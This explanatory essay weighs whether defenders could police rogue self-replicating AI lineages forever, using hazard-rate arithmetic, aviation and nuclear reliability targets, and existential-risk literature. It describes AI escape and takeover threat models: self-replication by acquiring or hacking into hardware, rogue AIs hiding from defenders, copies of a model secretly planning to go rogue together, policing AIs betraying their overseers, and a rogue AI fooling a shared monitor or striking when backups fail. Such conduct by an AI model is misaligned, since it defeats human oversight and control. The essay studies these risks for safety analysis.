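# Can defenders stop every rogue AI forever? Cumulative failure risk in policing self-replicating AI

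## What is the argument that defenders must eventually fail?

An AI system is software, and it can run on any suitable computer that holds a copy of it. A *rogue AI lineage* is an AI system outside anyone's authorised control, together with all the copies and modified descendants it produces. The people, institutions and trustworthy AI systems that work to prevent, detect and remove such lineages make up a *policing regime*. Philosophers and AI safety researchers disagree about whether a policing regime could succeed for good, rather than for a few decades. The case for pessimism runs as follows:

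1. Rogue AI lineages keep arising, however careful developers are.
2. Each lineage has some chance, perhaps a tiny one, of getting past the policing regime.
3. One catastrophic escape is enough to end human control of the future, and nobody can undo it.
4. The chance of a catastrophic escape in each period never falls towards zero.
5. Therefore, over a long enough time, a catastrophic escape becomes nearly certain.

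An *escape* is the moment an AI system begins to run and copy itself outside authorised control. Many escapes might have no lasting effect, because the copies crash, lose access to computers or are shut down by defenders within hours. A *catastrophic escape* is one that defenders can no longer reverse and that ends human control of the future. In this argument, only a catastrophic escape counts as failure.

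In the study of reliability, the *hazard rate* is the chance of failure in one period, such as a year, given that no failure has happened yet. *Cumulative risk* is the chance of at least one failure over a span of years. The number of lineages and the chance that each one succeeds determine the hazard rate. For example, if a thousand lineages arise in a year and each has a one in ten million chance of a catastrophic escape, the hazard rate for that year is about one in ten thousand. Because failure is permanent, even a century of successes cannot make up for a single loss. If the hazard rate always stays above some fixed level greater than zero, however low, cumulative risk approaches 100% over time.

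### Copying, variation and selection

Most of what a modern AI model has learned is stored in its *weights*, a large file of numbers that training adjusts. A computer has to load the weights before they can do anything, so a working agent (an AI system that takes actions, such as running commands on a machine) also needs application code and a runtime environment, which is the supporting software. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a technical report on AI risks, defines self-replication as an agent deploying a complete, working replica of itself, including all these parts, on other machines without human supervision. To do this, the agent has to find a machine with enough of the right chips, pay for access or hack in, copy the files over, install the supporting software and start the new copy, which can then repeat the process.

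This growth is exponential because the number of new copies each day is proportional to the number already running. A lineage that doubled daily from a single copy would have about a thousand members after ten days and a million after twenty, if it could find the hardware. Animals multiply far more slowly, partly because their young take time to mature. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) pointed out that a software copy needs no such time because it is identical to its original. He thought a population of "uploads", human minds running as software, could double in days or less, and that AIs could reproduce just as easily. Exponential growth can't last, because, as Bostrom noted, even a civilisation spreading in all directions at the speed of light would gain resources only polynomially, which is too slow to keep up. A rogue lineage would run short of chips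 long before reaching that limit, and the outcome for defenders depends on how much it controls by then.

Copying alone does not make a population evolve. The geneticist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions under which a population evolves by natural selection. Individuals must differ (variation), later versions must resemble earlier ones (retention), and some variants must spread faster than others (differential fitness). None of these conditions refers to genes, and *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) applies them to AI.

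AI systems vary because developers retrain them and users adapt them to particular tasks, and a capable AI could also edit its own code. Random copying errors, which are important in biology, matter little for software, because Bostrom expected error-correcting codes and repeated checks to nearly eliminate them. He added that learning, or joining separately built modules, can have unforeseen effects. Retention is easier still, because a new version usually starts from an old one, and Hendrycks counts imitation as retention too. Hendrycks also stressed that AIs could evolve quickly, because evolution depends on the number of generations rather than years, and he thought millions or billions of AI generations could pass within one human lifetime.

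Selection then follows from unequal growth. Suppose a rogue lineage contains a thousand copies that double every two days and one altered copy that doubles every day. After twenty days there are roughly a million of each type. After forty days the altered type outnumbers the other by about a thousand to one. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) model human and AI populations that affect each other's growth. They observe that AI systems can become more common simply because their behaviour supports more replication, even if they have no intention to reproduce.

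The argument depends largely on who controls reproduction. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria of success and decide what gets copied, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) find the distinction useful but think regulators will struggle to apply it until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. Commercial models today mostly have breeders, but a rogue lineage has none. Defenders are part of its environment, and because they remove only the copies they can find, the copies that escape detection survive.

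### What a policing regime does

Prevention covers whatever keeps a lineage from starting. Developers can guard model weights against theft and train AI systems not to attempt escape, and governments can restrict who runs large numbers of advanced chips. Müller and colleagues want the reproduction of AI systems to remain under centralised human control that is "absolute and complete", according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute that announced their work. The pessimist doubts that anyone can meet this standard every year forever.

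Detection means noticing a lineage that prevention missed, through signs such as unexplained computing loads, stolen passwords or payments that no person authorised. Removal means shutting down the machines, deleting the copies and closing the gap that let them spread. A lineage grows only while it makes copies faster than defenders remove them, so defenders need not act instantly, but they must remove every copy because one survivor can start the growth again.

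In *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity?*, the AI researcher David Krueger (2026) describes an exercise in Washington in which participants responded to a conspicuously rogue AI by unplugging servers all over the world. Locking things down properly took a few months of game time, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a handful of computers. Most participants agreed that it would probably outmanoeuvre everyone else in the end. We can learn from such a game what its players find plausible, but we can't use it to estimate how often this would happen. The players had also switched off every AI that might have helped them search.

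### Two arguments that resemble it

Much writing about rogue AI is about who would win a fight. Krueger discusses alignment researcher Paul Christiano's "strategy-stealing assumption", which holds that aligned AIs (those that act as people intend) can compete for control just as hard as rogue ones, so numbers decide the contest. Suppose this is right, and the defenders also have a thousand times the computing power of any rogue lineage. They will win almost every encounter, but the argument from cumulative risk still applies, because it requires only that they lose now and then, at a rate that does not dwindle. Evidence that defenders are far stronger than rogue AIs therefore helps estimate how long they can expect to last, but it cannot by itself show that they will last forever.

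The argument assumes that the defenders stay loyal for as long as they exist. In practice, the AIs that do the policing might turn on the people they serve, or the officials in charge might use the regime to oppress everyone else. Krueger mentions a scenario now common among researchers, in which all the copies of one model go rogue together after a long period of secret planning. These dangers would add to the hazard rate of any real policing regime. Because the argument already assumes loyal defenders, better safeguards against corrupt police would not answer it, though they may be worth having for other reasons.

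### Where the argument comes from

Bostrom's essay, an early draft of which circulated in 2001, had a wider subject than escaped AIs. He feared that competition among uploads and other digital minds might favour beings with no consciousness, or with no joy in their lives, and he asked whether anyone could prevent it. He thought it infeasible to stop such variants from ever arising unless society banned experiment and stopped changing. Even a small minority of them, he argued, would multiply and eventually dominate. These are early versions of the claims that rogue lineages keep arising and that one success is enough.

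Bostrom concluded that only a *singleton* could control evolution. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines the term as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy. A singleton could be a world government or a stable alliance of leading powers.

Philosophers who study humanity's long-run survival reached similar arithmetic when they asked how valuable it is to reduce extinction risk now, since the answer depends on how much risk remains afterwards. A forum summary of David Thorstad's *High Risk, Low Reward* describes the "time of perils" hypothesis, in which humanity passes through a period of elevated risk lasting less than 50 centuries and then faces a risk below 1% per century. Thorstad argues that the case for treating extinction risk as overwhelmingly important needs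 an assumption about that strong. Even this optimistic hypothesis is compatible with eventual failure. At a constant risk of 1% per century, humanity would survive for about ten thousand years on average.

In 2023, Hendrycks made natural selection among AIs central to his argument. He was concerned about competition between companies and between militaries. He expects that even if some developers build altruistic AIs, others will build less scrupulous ones that win out. This can happen without any AI escaping, so his argument is related to the one about policing but distinct from it. His point that making some AIs safe does not remove the danger from the rest also applies to policing.

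In a later forum post, *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), Katzke (2024) argued that a good plan should keep lowering the yearly risk instead of holding it at a constant low level, because even a 1% yearly risk adds up to about 63% over a century. One reader replied that a constant rate would be acceptable if it were low enough that failures were many millions of years apart on average. This reply is fair for anyone who cares more about a long future than an endless one.

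Later in 2024, Seth Herd's *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* argued that someone would eventually order an obedient AI to attack, and that a few rival powers might survive this situation "but not indefinitely". Krueger's 2026 post comes closest to the policing problem. He thinks some instance of a superintelligent AI is practically guaranteed to go rogue if the world stays on its present course. He then asks whether defenders would have to keep building more powerful AI indefinitely, in case a rogue one is hiding somewhere.

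### The premise most open to dispute

Critics have so far focused more on timing than on the argument's structure. In a journal exchange, the philosopher Maarten Boudry accepted that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a serious threat, but thought Müller and colleagues had overstated how close it is. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered that uncertainty about the date is a reason to act early. The date hardly matters to a claim about the very long run, which requires only that rogue lineages eventually start appearing and keep doing so. It is also hard to believe that any defence has no chance at all of being beaten. Whether one lineage could end human control is more contentious, and Krueger himself thinks the answer depends on what opposes the lineage.

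Premise 4, the claim that the chance of a catastrophic escape never falls towards zero, has the weakest support. It covers every future period, including those in which defenders and rogue AIs will be unlike any that exist today, so no record of past years could establish it. One reason to expect a decline is that defenders can study each failed escape and close the route it used. In a footnote about a singleton that colonises space, Bostrom imagined safety standards for reproduction that rise with technology, so that the probability of defection "asymptotically approaches zero". But he was describing the singleton's own authorised offspring, which, unlike rogue lineages, submit to inspection. Katzke, writing about AI risk in general, thought that the total risk might approach a limit if the yearly risk kept falling.

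There are also reasons to expect that the yearly risk won't fall, or will stop falling. Rogue AIs may improve as the defences do, and as the number of AI systems grows, there are more chances for one to go wrong. In Lo and Zhao's model, harsh penalties combined with imperfect evaluation can favour evasion over compliance. Failure is still eventually certain if the risk keeps falling but does so too slowly. The dispute over premise 4 is therefore also about how fast the yearly risk would have to fall, and whether anything about the contest between defenders and rogue AIs would make it fall that fast.

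## How reliable would policing have to be?

A constant yearly risk is the simplest case, and it gives a standard against which to judge any hope that the risk will fall. Suppose that a policing regime has the same chance p of a catastrophic escape every year. It gets through one year with probability 1 − p. To get through two years it has to succeed twice, with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), so its chance of getting through n years without failure is (1 − p)^n. Even a small p does great damage when n is large:

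| Chance of failure each year | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 0.004% | effectively zero |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 37% | effectively zero |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 90% | effectively zero |
| 1 in 1 million | 99.99% | 99.9% | 37% |
| 1 in 10 million | 99.999% | 99.99% | 90% |

The same percentages recur because, for small p, the chance of survival depends almost entirely on n × p. This product is the *total hazard*, the yearly hazard rate added up over all the years. It is not a probability, since it can exceed 1, but it determines one. The chance of survival is close to e^(−np), where e is about 2.718. A total hazard of 0.1 leaves a 90% chance of survival, 1 leaves 37%, and 10 leaves about 1 chance in 20,000.

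The same formula gives the highest yearly risk of failure, p, that defenders can accept if they want a chance S of surviving n years. That limit is 1 − S^(1/n), or roughly −ln(S)/n. For a 90% chance of survival, −ln(0.9) is about 0.105, so the yearly risk can be at most about 0.105 divided by the number of years. That is about 1 in 10,000 for a thousand years and about 1 in 10 million for a million years. Over a thousand years, a 50% chance of survival would allow a yearly risk of about 1 in 1,400, while a 99% chance would require about 1 in 100,000.

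If policing has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing each year, the average time until failure is 1,000 years, but the chance of lasting that long is only 37%, because a few very long runs pull the average up. For a 90% chance of lasting a given time, the average time until failure has to be nearly ten times that long.

### From years to attempts

If rogue AI lineages make m attempts a year, defenders have to stop all m × n attempts over n years. Let q be the probability that any one attempt succeeds, and suppose there are 10,000 attempts a year, a figure chosen only for illustration because nobody knows how many a real regime would face. Over a thousand years that makes 10 million attempts, and a 90% chance of stopping them all requires q to be no higher than about 1 in 100 million. Over a million years, the limit is about 1 in 100 billion.

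If attempts grow tenfold because the world runs ten times as many AI systems, defenders have to cut their failure rate to a tenth to keep the overall risk the same. Developers who prevent nine out of ten attempts from starting reduce the risk as much as defenders who cut their failure rate to a tenth.

The requirement of 1 in 100 million is also an average, and attempts would vary widely in their chance of success. Most might be hopeless, such as a confused agent copying itself to a server whose operators shut it down the same day. If only ten of the 10,000 attempts each year could succeed, defenders could meet the same yearly standard with a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 against those ten. That requirement is much looser, but it applies to the most capable opponents they would face.

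### Layers that fail together

No single safeguard is likely to work 99,999,999 times out of 100 million, so defenders would have to combine several. If prevention, detection and removal each miss 1% of attempts and fail independently, an attempt gets past all three with probability 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. In theory, a fourth independent layer with the same miss rate would reduce this to one in 100 million, the standard just derived.

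The calculation assumes that the layers fail independently. If the same 1% of attempts defeats every layer, the combined miss rate is 1%, and the second and third layers add nothing. Even a small overlap limits how much extra layers can help. If one attempt in a thousand exploits a weakness common to all the layers, and they are otherwise independent, the combined miss rate is about 1 in 1,000 with either three layers or thirty. To reach 1 in 100 million, defenders would have to reduce the share of attempts that exploit a common weakness to below 1 in 100 million.

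A policing regime could easily have such weaknesses even if every defender were loyal. The same AI model might screen new systems, search networks for stray copies and direct their removal, so a rogue AI that had learned to fool it at one stage could perhaps fool it at all three. Different models trained on much the same data might also share a blind spot.

Aircraft engineers have long worried about the same problem. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), from the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States, advises manufacturers on how to show that an equipment failure won't bring down an aeroplane. It treats any set of failures that "cannot be shown to be independent" as a single failure, and with narrow exceptions it does not allow a single failure to be catastrophic, however improbable it seems. Manufacturers have to look for equipment that sits too close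 together, outside events such as fires and bird strikes that could disable several systems at once, and design or maintenance errors that the systems share. By this standard, three monitors built on one AI model would count as one layer until someone showed that they fail independently.

### Surviving for a billion years

Philosophers have applied the constant-risk formula to far longer periods. In 2013 Bostrom imagined humanity staying on Earth for another billion years with a population of one billion, which would allow about 10^16 future lives. He argued that cutting the risk of existential catastrophe by a millionth of one percentage point would be worth at least a hundred million lives. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, objected that this reduction is larger than it sounds, because it is a change in cumulative risk over the whole billion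 years. He asked how low the risk per century would have to be to give humanity even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting that long.

A billion years is ten million centuries, so the chance of surviving that long is (1 − r)^10,000,000, where r is the risk per century. Thorstad calculated that a 1 in 100 million chance of survival would require r to be about 1.6 in a million. The formula actually gives 1.84 in a million, since −ln(10^−8) is 18.4, and at his figure the chance of survival would be about 1 in 9 million, but the slip doesn't affect his argument. He noted that many of the writers he was criticising put the risk in this century at 15 to 20%, so the risk would have to fall by a factor of around 100,000 to give even this tiny chance of survival.

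Under the same formula, cutting the risk per century by a factor of only about 175 would raise the chance of lasting a billion years from 1 in 100 million to 90%. The remaining risk would be about 1 in 100 million per century. Survival over a fixed period goes from nearly impossible to likely within a fairly narrow range of risk, so defenders who seem to have almost no chance may not be far from a good one, if they can make large improvements at all.

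*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a forum post of December 2025, disputed the assumption that risk is constant. The post accepted the arithmetic and added its own example, in which a risk of 0.001% per thousand years leaves only about a 0.0045% chance of surviving a billion years. But it argued that people should also give some credence to the possibility that humanity reaches a lasting state in which the risk is close to zero, perhaps with the help of very advanced AI. If there is a 10% chance that such a state is possible, and a 10% chance that humanity survives long enough to reach it, the chance of very long survival is about 1%, a million times the 1 in 100 million that Thorstad considered.

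This objection is mathematically correct. Anyone who is unsure whether the risk is constant should average over the possibilities, and over a billion years the hopeful ones dominate the average, even if they are improbable. The weak point is the 10%, an illustrative figure that the author did not derive from anything. One reader replied that the case for reducing existential risk now needed an extra premise, that some risky technology can remove the risk from all the others. Someone hopeful about policing needs a similar premise, that the defenders' advantage could become overwhelming and stay so.

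### Years that succeed together

That averaging is an example of correlation between years, which helps the defenders. Correlated events tend to go the same way, and a regime lasts only if every year succeeds, so correlation makes it more likely to last. Correlation between layers hurts the defenders because a rogue AI gets through only if every layer fails, and correlated layers are more likely to fail together.

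Suppose defenders can't tell which of two equally likely worlds they live in. In one, their methods are completely sound, and the yearly risk of failure is zero. In the other, their methods have a hidden weakness, and the yearly risk is 2%. Given what they know, the risk of failure in the first year is 1%, the same as in the top row of the table. But their chance of lasting a century is 57% instead of 37%, and their chance of lasting a thousand years is 50% instead of 0.004%.

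The defenders in this example are no safer in the coming year than before. They have an even chance of living in the bad world, where failure comes after 50 years on average. As years pass without a failure, they can become more confident that they live in the good world, but it is hard to say how much more confident they should be.

How much the correlation helps depends on how low the risk is in the better case. If the yearly risk is equally likely to be 0.5% or 1.5%, it again averages 1%. The chance of lasting a thousand years is then about 0.3%, which is nearly eighty times better than with a known risk of 1%, but it keeps shrinking towards zero over longer periods. Uncertainty about the yearly risk can keep the chance of survival above zero in the long run only if it is possible that the risk is zero or keeps falling fast enough.

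So it matters whether policing resembles one test or many. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, another reply to Thorstad, treats the danger from superintelligent AI as largely a single test. It quotes Talbot Page's remark that in such cases "there is only one 'trial'", because either the catastrophic hypothesis holds or it does not. On this view, if superintelligence is impossible or humanity survives its arrival, it won't kill us.

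The single-trial view seems half right for policing. Some important unknowns are fixed facts, such as whether any inspection method can reliably expose a deceptive AI. If one can, that will hold every year. But rogue lineages keep arising, and whether one finds an unguarded data centre is partly luck. The single-trial view accounts for the fixed unknowns but not for this repeated risk, which accumulates over time.

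### What aviation and nuclear power have achieved

Commercial aviation has worked harder than most industries to avoid rare disasters. According to IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, airlines had one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights between 2021 and 2025, compared with one for every 3.5 million a decade earlier. Suppose defenders stopped escape attempts as reliably as airlines complete flights without a fatal accident. With 10,000 attempts a year, they would have an 84% chance of stopping every attempt for a century and a 17% chance of doing so for a thousand years. To raise the thousand-year chance to 90%, they would need a failure rate about 17 times lower than the airlines'.

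Aircraft designers aim higher than this for individual systems. The FAA wants the probability of each kind of catastrophic equipment failure to be on the order of one in a billion per flight hour or less. The number goes back to Concorde in the 1960s, when British regulators estimated that a severe accident happened about once in a million flight hours and that the aircraft's systems caused a tenth of these accidents. They set a limit of one in 10 million per hour for all such failures together. They assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred possible catastrophic failures and divided the limit equally among them, which allowed each one in a billion.

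If a policing regime ran continuously with a combined failure rate of one in 10 million per hour, it would have about a 1 in 1,100 chance of failing each year and a 42% chance of lasting a thousand years. Even this comparison with aviation is generous, because the FAA warns that these values are aids to analysis and do not represent goals or expectations for accident rates.

Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp (2026) surveyed national nuclear rules in *Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment*. They found that most numerical limits and objectives for damage to the reactor core lie between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 per reactor per year, with a few as low as 1 in a million. Defenders would need a risk of 1 in 10,000 per year for a 90% chance of lasting a thousand years, but that risk is for the whole world rather than for one reactor. IMechE, a British engineering institution,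 counted 436 civil power reactors in operation. If each had a risk of 1 in 100,000, the chance of core damage somewhere would be about 1 in 230 each year. To lower that worldwide chance to 1 in 10,000, each reactor would need a risk of about 1 in 4 million.

The survey's targets for individual safety systems are closer to the per-attempt standard, because they apply each time a system has to act. Canada, India and Romania want such systems to fail less than once in every 1,000 times they are needed, and Canada wants failures to shut down a reactor to be rarer than 1 in 100,000. Three independent safeguards that each fail once in 1,000 attempts would together miss one attempt in a billion, a tenth of the 1 in 100 million that the example allows. Regulators therefore already ask for components reliable enough to build such a defence, but it is uncertain whether anyone could keep the components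 independent.

A reliability target is easier to meet on paper than in practice. Nuclear engineers estimate the risk of an accident with *probabilistic risk assessment*, in which they model the combinations of broken equipment, human error and outside events that could cause one and estimate how likely these are. A book chapter, *General Conclusions*, counts 11 core meltdowns in 14,400 reactor-years, or about one in 1,300, and finds this rate 10 to 100 times higher than such assessments imply. The rate depends on which accidents and reactors are included. IMechE counted only Chernobyl, Three Mile Island and Windscale and got one meltdown in 4,600 reactor-years, which is still worse than 1 in 10,000.

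Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, used Bayesian statistics, a method for revising probabilities in light of evidence, to compare the nuclear industry's predictions with the accident record. He concluded that the record ruled out the predictions with very high confidence. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) reports that George Apostolakis, a commissioner of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, feared that critics who used simple worldwide statistics to challenge risk models were oversimplifying. Reactors differ a great deal, and there have been few accidents from which to calculate a rate.

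An error of this size would make policing far less likely to succeed. If defenders calculated a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 and the true risk were ten times higher, their chance of lasting a thousand years would be 37% instead of 90%. If it were a hundred times higher, the chance would be 0.004%. To be confident of meeting the standard, defenders would have to aim for a calculated risk well below what it allows.

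The aviation and nuclear figures also exclude deliberate harm, which is most of what police deal with. The FAA's analysis covers external events such as lightning and bird strikes but not sabotage, and Gordon and colleagues record that France's core-damage limit for new reactors excludes malicious acts. Unlike a worn valve, a capable rogue AI might look for a moment when the backup is out of service. It could then make failures coincide that would rarely do so by chance.

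Airlines and their regulators improved largely by studying crashes. IATA presses governments to publish accident investigations because they help prevent later accidents. Defenders could learn from failed escapes in the same way, but not from a catastrophic escape. They would therefore have to meet a stricter standard than aviation's without ever seeing the kind of failure they most need to prevent.

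## Can policing go on forever without failure becoming certain?

A policing regime with a constant yearly risk of failure, however small, eventually fails. A regime can last forever only if its risk falls fast enough. Provided that no single period carries a 100% risk, the chance of surviving forever is above zero exactly when the total hazard, the sum of the risks over all periods, is finite.

To see why, let p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on be the risk of failure in each period. The chance of surviving every period is (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × (1 − p₃) and so on. Each factor 1 − p is at most e^(−p), so the product is at most e^(−H), where H is the total hazard, p₁ + p₂ + p₃ and so on. If H grows without limit, the product shrinks to zero. If H is finite, the risks after some point add up to less than one half. The chance of failing after that point can't exceed their sum, so it is below 50%. The regime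 also has some chance of surviving each of the finitely many earlier periods, so its chance of never failing is above zero.

Suppose the risk of failure is 1/2 in the first year, 1/3 in the second, 1/4 in the third and so on. The chance of surviving n years is then 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × ... × n/(n + 1), which simplifies to 1/(n + 1). The chance of survival therefore falls towards zero even though the yearly risk does too. A regime that had lasted 999 years would face a risk of only about 1 in 1,000 in the next year, but it would have a 10% chance of lasting through year 9,999.

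Suppose the yearly risks of failure are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The chance of surviving n years is then (n + 2)/(2n + 2), which falls from 75% after the first year toward 50%. Most of the risk comes early, so a regime that got through the first 999 years would have a 99.9% chance of lasting forever.

| How the yearly risk behaves | Total hazard | Chance of surviving forever |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1 in 1,000 | infinite | zero |
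| 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on | infinite | zero |
| 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on | about 0.64 | 50% |
| Starts at 1 in 1,000 and falls by 1% a year | 0.1 | about 90% |
| The same, but never drops below 1 in a billion | infinite | zero |

When the annual risk of failure falls by a fixed percentage each year, the total hazard over all time is the starting risk divided by that percentage. A constant annual risk of 1 in 1,000 is ten times too high for a 90% chance of lasting a thousand years. If that risk instead falls by 1% a year, halving about every 69 years, the regime has a 90% chance of lasting forever, but only if the risk never stops falling. If it stopped falling at one in a billion a year, that would make almost no difference for the first million years, but failure would eventually be certain.

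Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, considered an individual who keeps backup copies, each with the same independent chance of destruction in any period, and who dies only if all the copies are destroyed in the same period. They proved that the number of copies need only grow with the logarithm of time for the individual to possibly survive forever. The same arithmetic applies to safeguards that must all fail before an AI can escape for good. If each safeguard has an independent 1 in 10 chance of failing in a given year, defenders could add two each time the policing regime's age grows tenfold, and would need only about 12 after a million years.

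Sandberg and Armstrong also noticed that if the risk falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is time, one extra copy is enough to avoid certain failure. Two independent safeguards with yearly failure risks of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on would both fail in the same year with probability 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, giving them an even chance of lasting forever. As with layered defences generally, independence is hard to achieve. Sandberg and Armstrong expected dangers common to all the copies to dominate in practice. If such a danger never falls towards zero, failure is eventually certain however many copies there are.

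### Growth and stagnation

The economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner applied the same condition to every existential catastrophe that humans might cause in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024). They treat time as continuous, so the chance of surviving until time t is e^(−H), where H is the area under the curve of the hazard rate up to t. In their simplest model, the hazard rate depends only on how advanced technology is. If technology stops advancing while the hazard rate is above zero, the rate stays constant, H grows without limit, and catastrophe becomes certain. They imagine a shock that returns the world to its state in 1924. The hazard rate may have been much lower then, but if people relived the nuclear standoffs of the past century often enough, disaster would presumably follow.

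A permanent freeze on AI development would therefore not be enough to make policing last. If a rogue AI lineage could still start and succeed under the freeze, and defences did not improve, the risk of failure in each period would again be constant.

In this model, faster progress along a fixed path reduces the time that humanity spends at each dangerous level. This lowers the total hazard if it is finite. If the total is infinite, a temporary burst of progress makes no difference to survival, but a permanently faster pace can sometimes make the total finite. These results hold only if everything that affects the risk speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which the hazard rate equals the danger of current technology multiplied by a safety factor that shrinks as 1/(1 + t)². If the danger grows more slowly than 1 + t, the total hazard is finite. If it grows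 faster, the total is infinite and survival is impossible. In policing, the danger might be the ability of rogue AIs, and the safety factor might be defences that improve on their own schedule. Speeding up AI without speeding up the defences could then make failure certain for a regime that would otherwise have had a chance of surviving.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simplest model gives no reason to expect the hazard rate to fall, so they consider whether growing wealth could lower it. Economists call it a "Kuznets curve" when some harm, such as pollution, first rises as a society grows richer and later falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner derive a similar curve for existential risk by imagining a planner who divides everything the economy could produce between consumption and safety. While people are poor, they value extra consumption more than extra safety, so the planner spends nothing on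 safety and the hazard rate rises with technology. Once people are richer, extra consumption benefits them little and they have more to lose, so the planner spends more and more on safety.

Whether this spending grows fast enough depends on γ (gamma), a number that measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If γ is above 1, the hazard rate eventually falls exponentially, and humanity has some chance of surviving forever. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard rate falls in proportion to 1/t, and catastrophe is certain, as it was with risks of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. If γ is below 1, the hazard rate levels off above zero.

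In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, γ is 1.5, technology grows by 2% a year and the hazard rate today is 0.1% a year. The hazard rate rises for about 25 years before it starts to fall, and humanity has about a 65% chance of surviving forever. In the long run the rate falls by only about 0.4% a year, so it takes more than 170 years to halve. They chose some of these figures to make the illustration clear, so the 65% isn't a forecast. The simulation is more useful for showing that even a slow decline in the hazard rate can give humanity a chance of surviving forever, provided the decline never stops.

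Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) released a revised draft under the same title on 23 December 2025. In the abstract of the 2024 draft, they argued that faster technological progress across the board typically lowers the chance that an existential catastrophe ever happens. In the new abstract, they find that the growth rate that minimises risk is "typically positive and may easily be high", though growth above that rate adds to the risk.

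Both drafts distinguish *state risk*, the danger of living with existing technology, from *transition risk*, the danger of developing something new. According to the revised draft, as quoted in a business newsletter, 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), if running experiments faster raises the danger more than proportionally, faster growth increases transition risk, so the safest growth rate may be finite. But the safest rate stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

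2PM uses this to argue against pausing technology at all, on the grounds that a freeze "mathematically guarantees eventual catastrophe". That is true only of a permanent freeze. A ten-year pause at a hazard rate of 0.1% a year adds 0.01 to the total hazard, and defenders who used the time well could easily reduce later hazard by more than that.

### Is a safe era coming?

The "time of perils" hypothesis is that risk is high now but will soon fall very low. Thorstad objects that its supporters mostly assert this rather than argue for it. In *High risk, low reward*, he points out that they usually attribute today's risk to powerful new technologies. Future technologies will probably be far more powerful, so by the same reasoning the risk should rise.

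Some supporters, including Carl Sagan and the philosopher Toby Ord, hope that humanity will grow wiser. Thorstad thinks they give little detail about how this would help, so he tries to estimate how much particular virtues could reduce risk. For instance, if all nations acted as one, each would consider everyone's safety instead of only its own citizens'. But a country with 5% of the world's population would then consider only twenty times as many people as before, and the increase would be smaller for India and China, which each have more than 15%. He thinks the required reduction in risk is orders of magnitude larger than this could achieve.

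Thorstad considers the Kuznets curve one of the best arguments for a coming safe era, but he had several doubts about an earlier version that Aschenbrenner published alone. In that version consumption drives the risk, whereas people who worry about rogue AI mostly blame technology. Safety research can also create dangers, since a country that can deflect asteroids away from Earth can deflect them towards it. And the model assumes that society spends the best possible amount on safety, but in practice one nation's spending benefits every nation, so each would prefer the others to pay.

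In their 2024 draft, Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that supporters have largely asserted the hypothesis without defending it strongly. In a footnote, they say they believe their new model is robust to Thorstad's criticism. The model does address his first doubt, because technology now raises the hazard rate directly. It deals less well with the danger from safety research. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that a society could always reduce the hazard rate by holding its consumption steady and spending all further growth on safety, and they acknowledge that without this assumption catastrophe is unavoidable unless consumption falls to zero. Thorstad's asteroid example is a reason to doubt that assumption. The new model also still has a single planner who spends sensibly, though in both drafts the planner may care little about the distant future.

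Thorstad left out the argument that advanced AI might end the time of perils, for example by putting civilisation under a single entity able to manage the risks, because he thought it raised too many questions for one paper. Hope for permanent policing depends on an argument of this kind, so his objections don't refute it. But his demand for a mechanism still applies. Anyone who expects AI defenders to bring about a safe era has to explain why the hazard rate would keep falling once rogue AIs are also advanced.

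### Not knowing the yearly risk

Defenders won't know which of these futures they are in. If they think a yearly risk that stays at 1% forever is as likely as one too small to matter, their chance of survival approaches 50% in the long run, as in the earlier example of two equally likely worlds.

A long record without failure should also make defenders more confident that their regime is safe. A regime with a yearly risk of 1% gets through 300 years without failure only about 5% of the time, while a safe one nearly always does. If defenders start out thinking the two cases are equally likely, then after 300 years without failure they should be about 95% confident that they are in the safe one (1 divided by 1.05). The risk they should expect in the coming year falls from 0.5% at the start to about 0.27% after one century and 0.05% after three, even though the actual risk has not changed.

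The climate economist Martin Weitzman found the same pattern in discount rates, which economists use to convert future benefits into present values. When people are unsure of the right rate, the lowest plausible one dominates over long periods, because higher rates make distant benefits worth almost nothing today and so add little to the average present value. Someone who thinks 1% and 4% a year equally likely should discount a benefit a thousand years away at about 1.07% a year.

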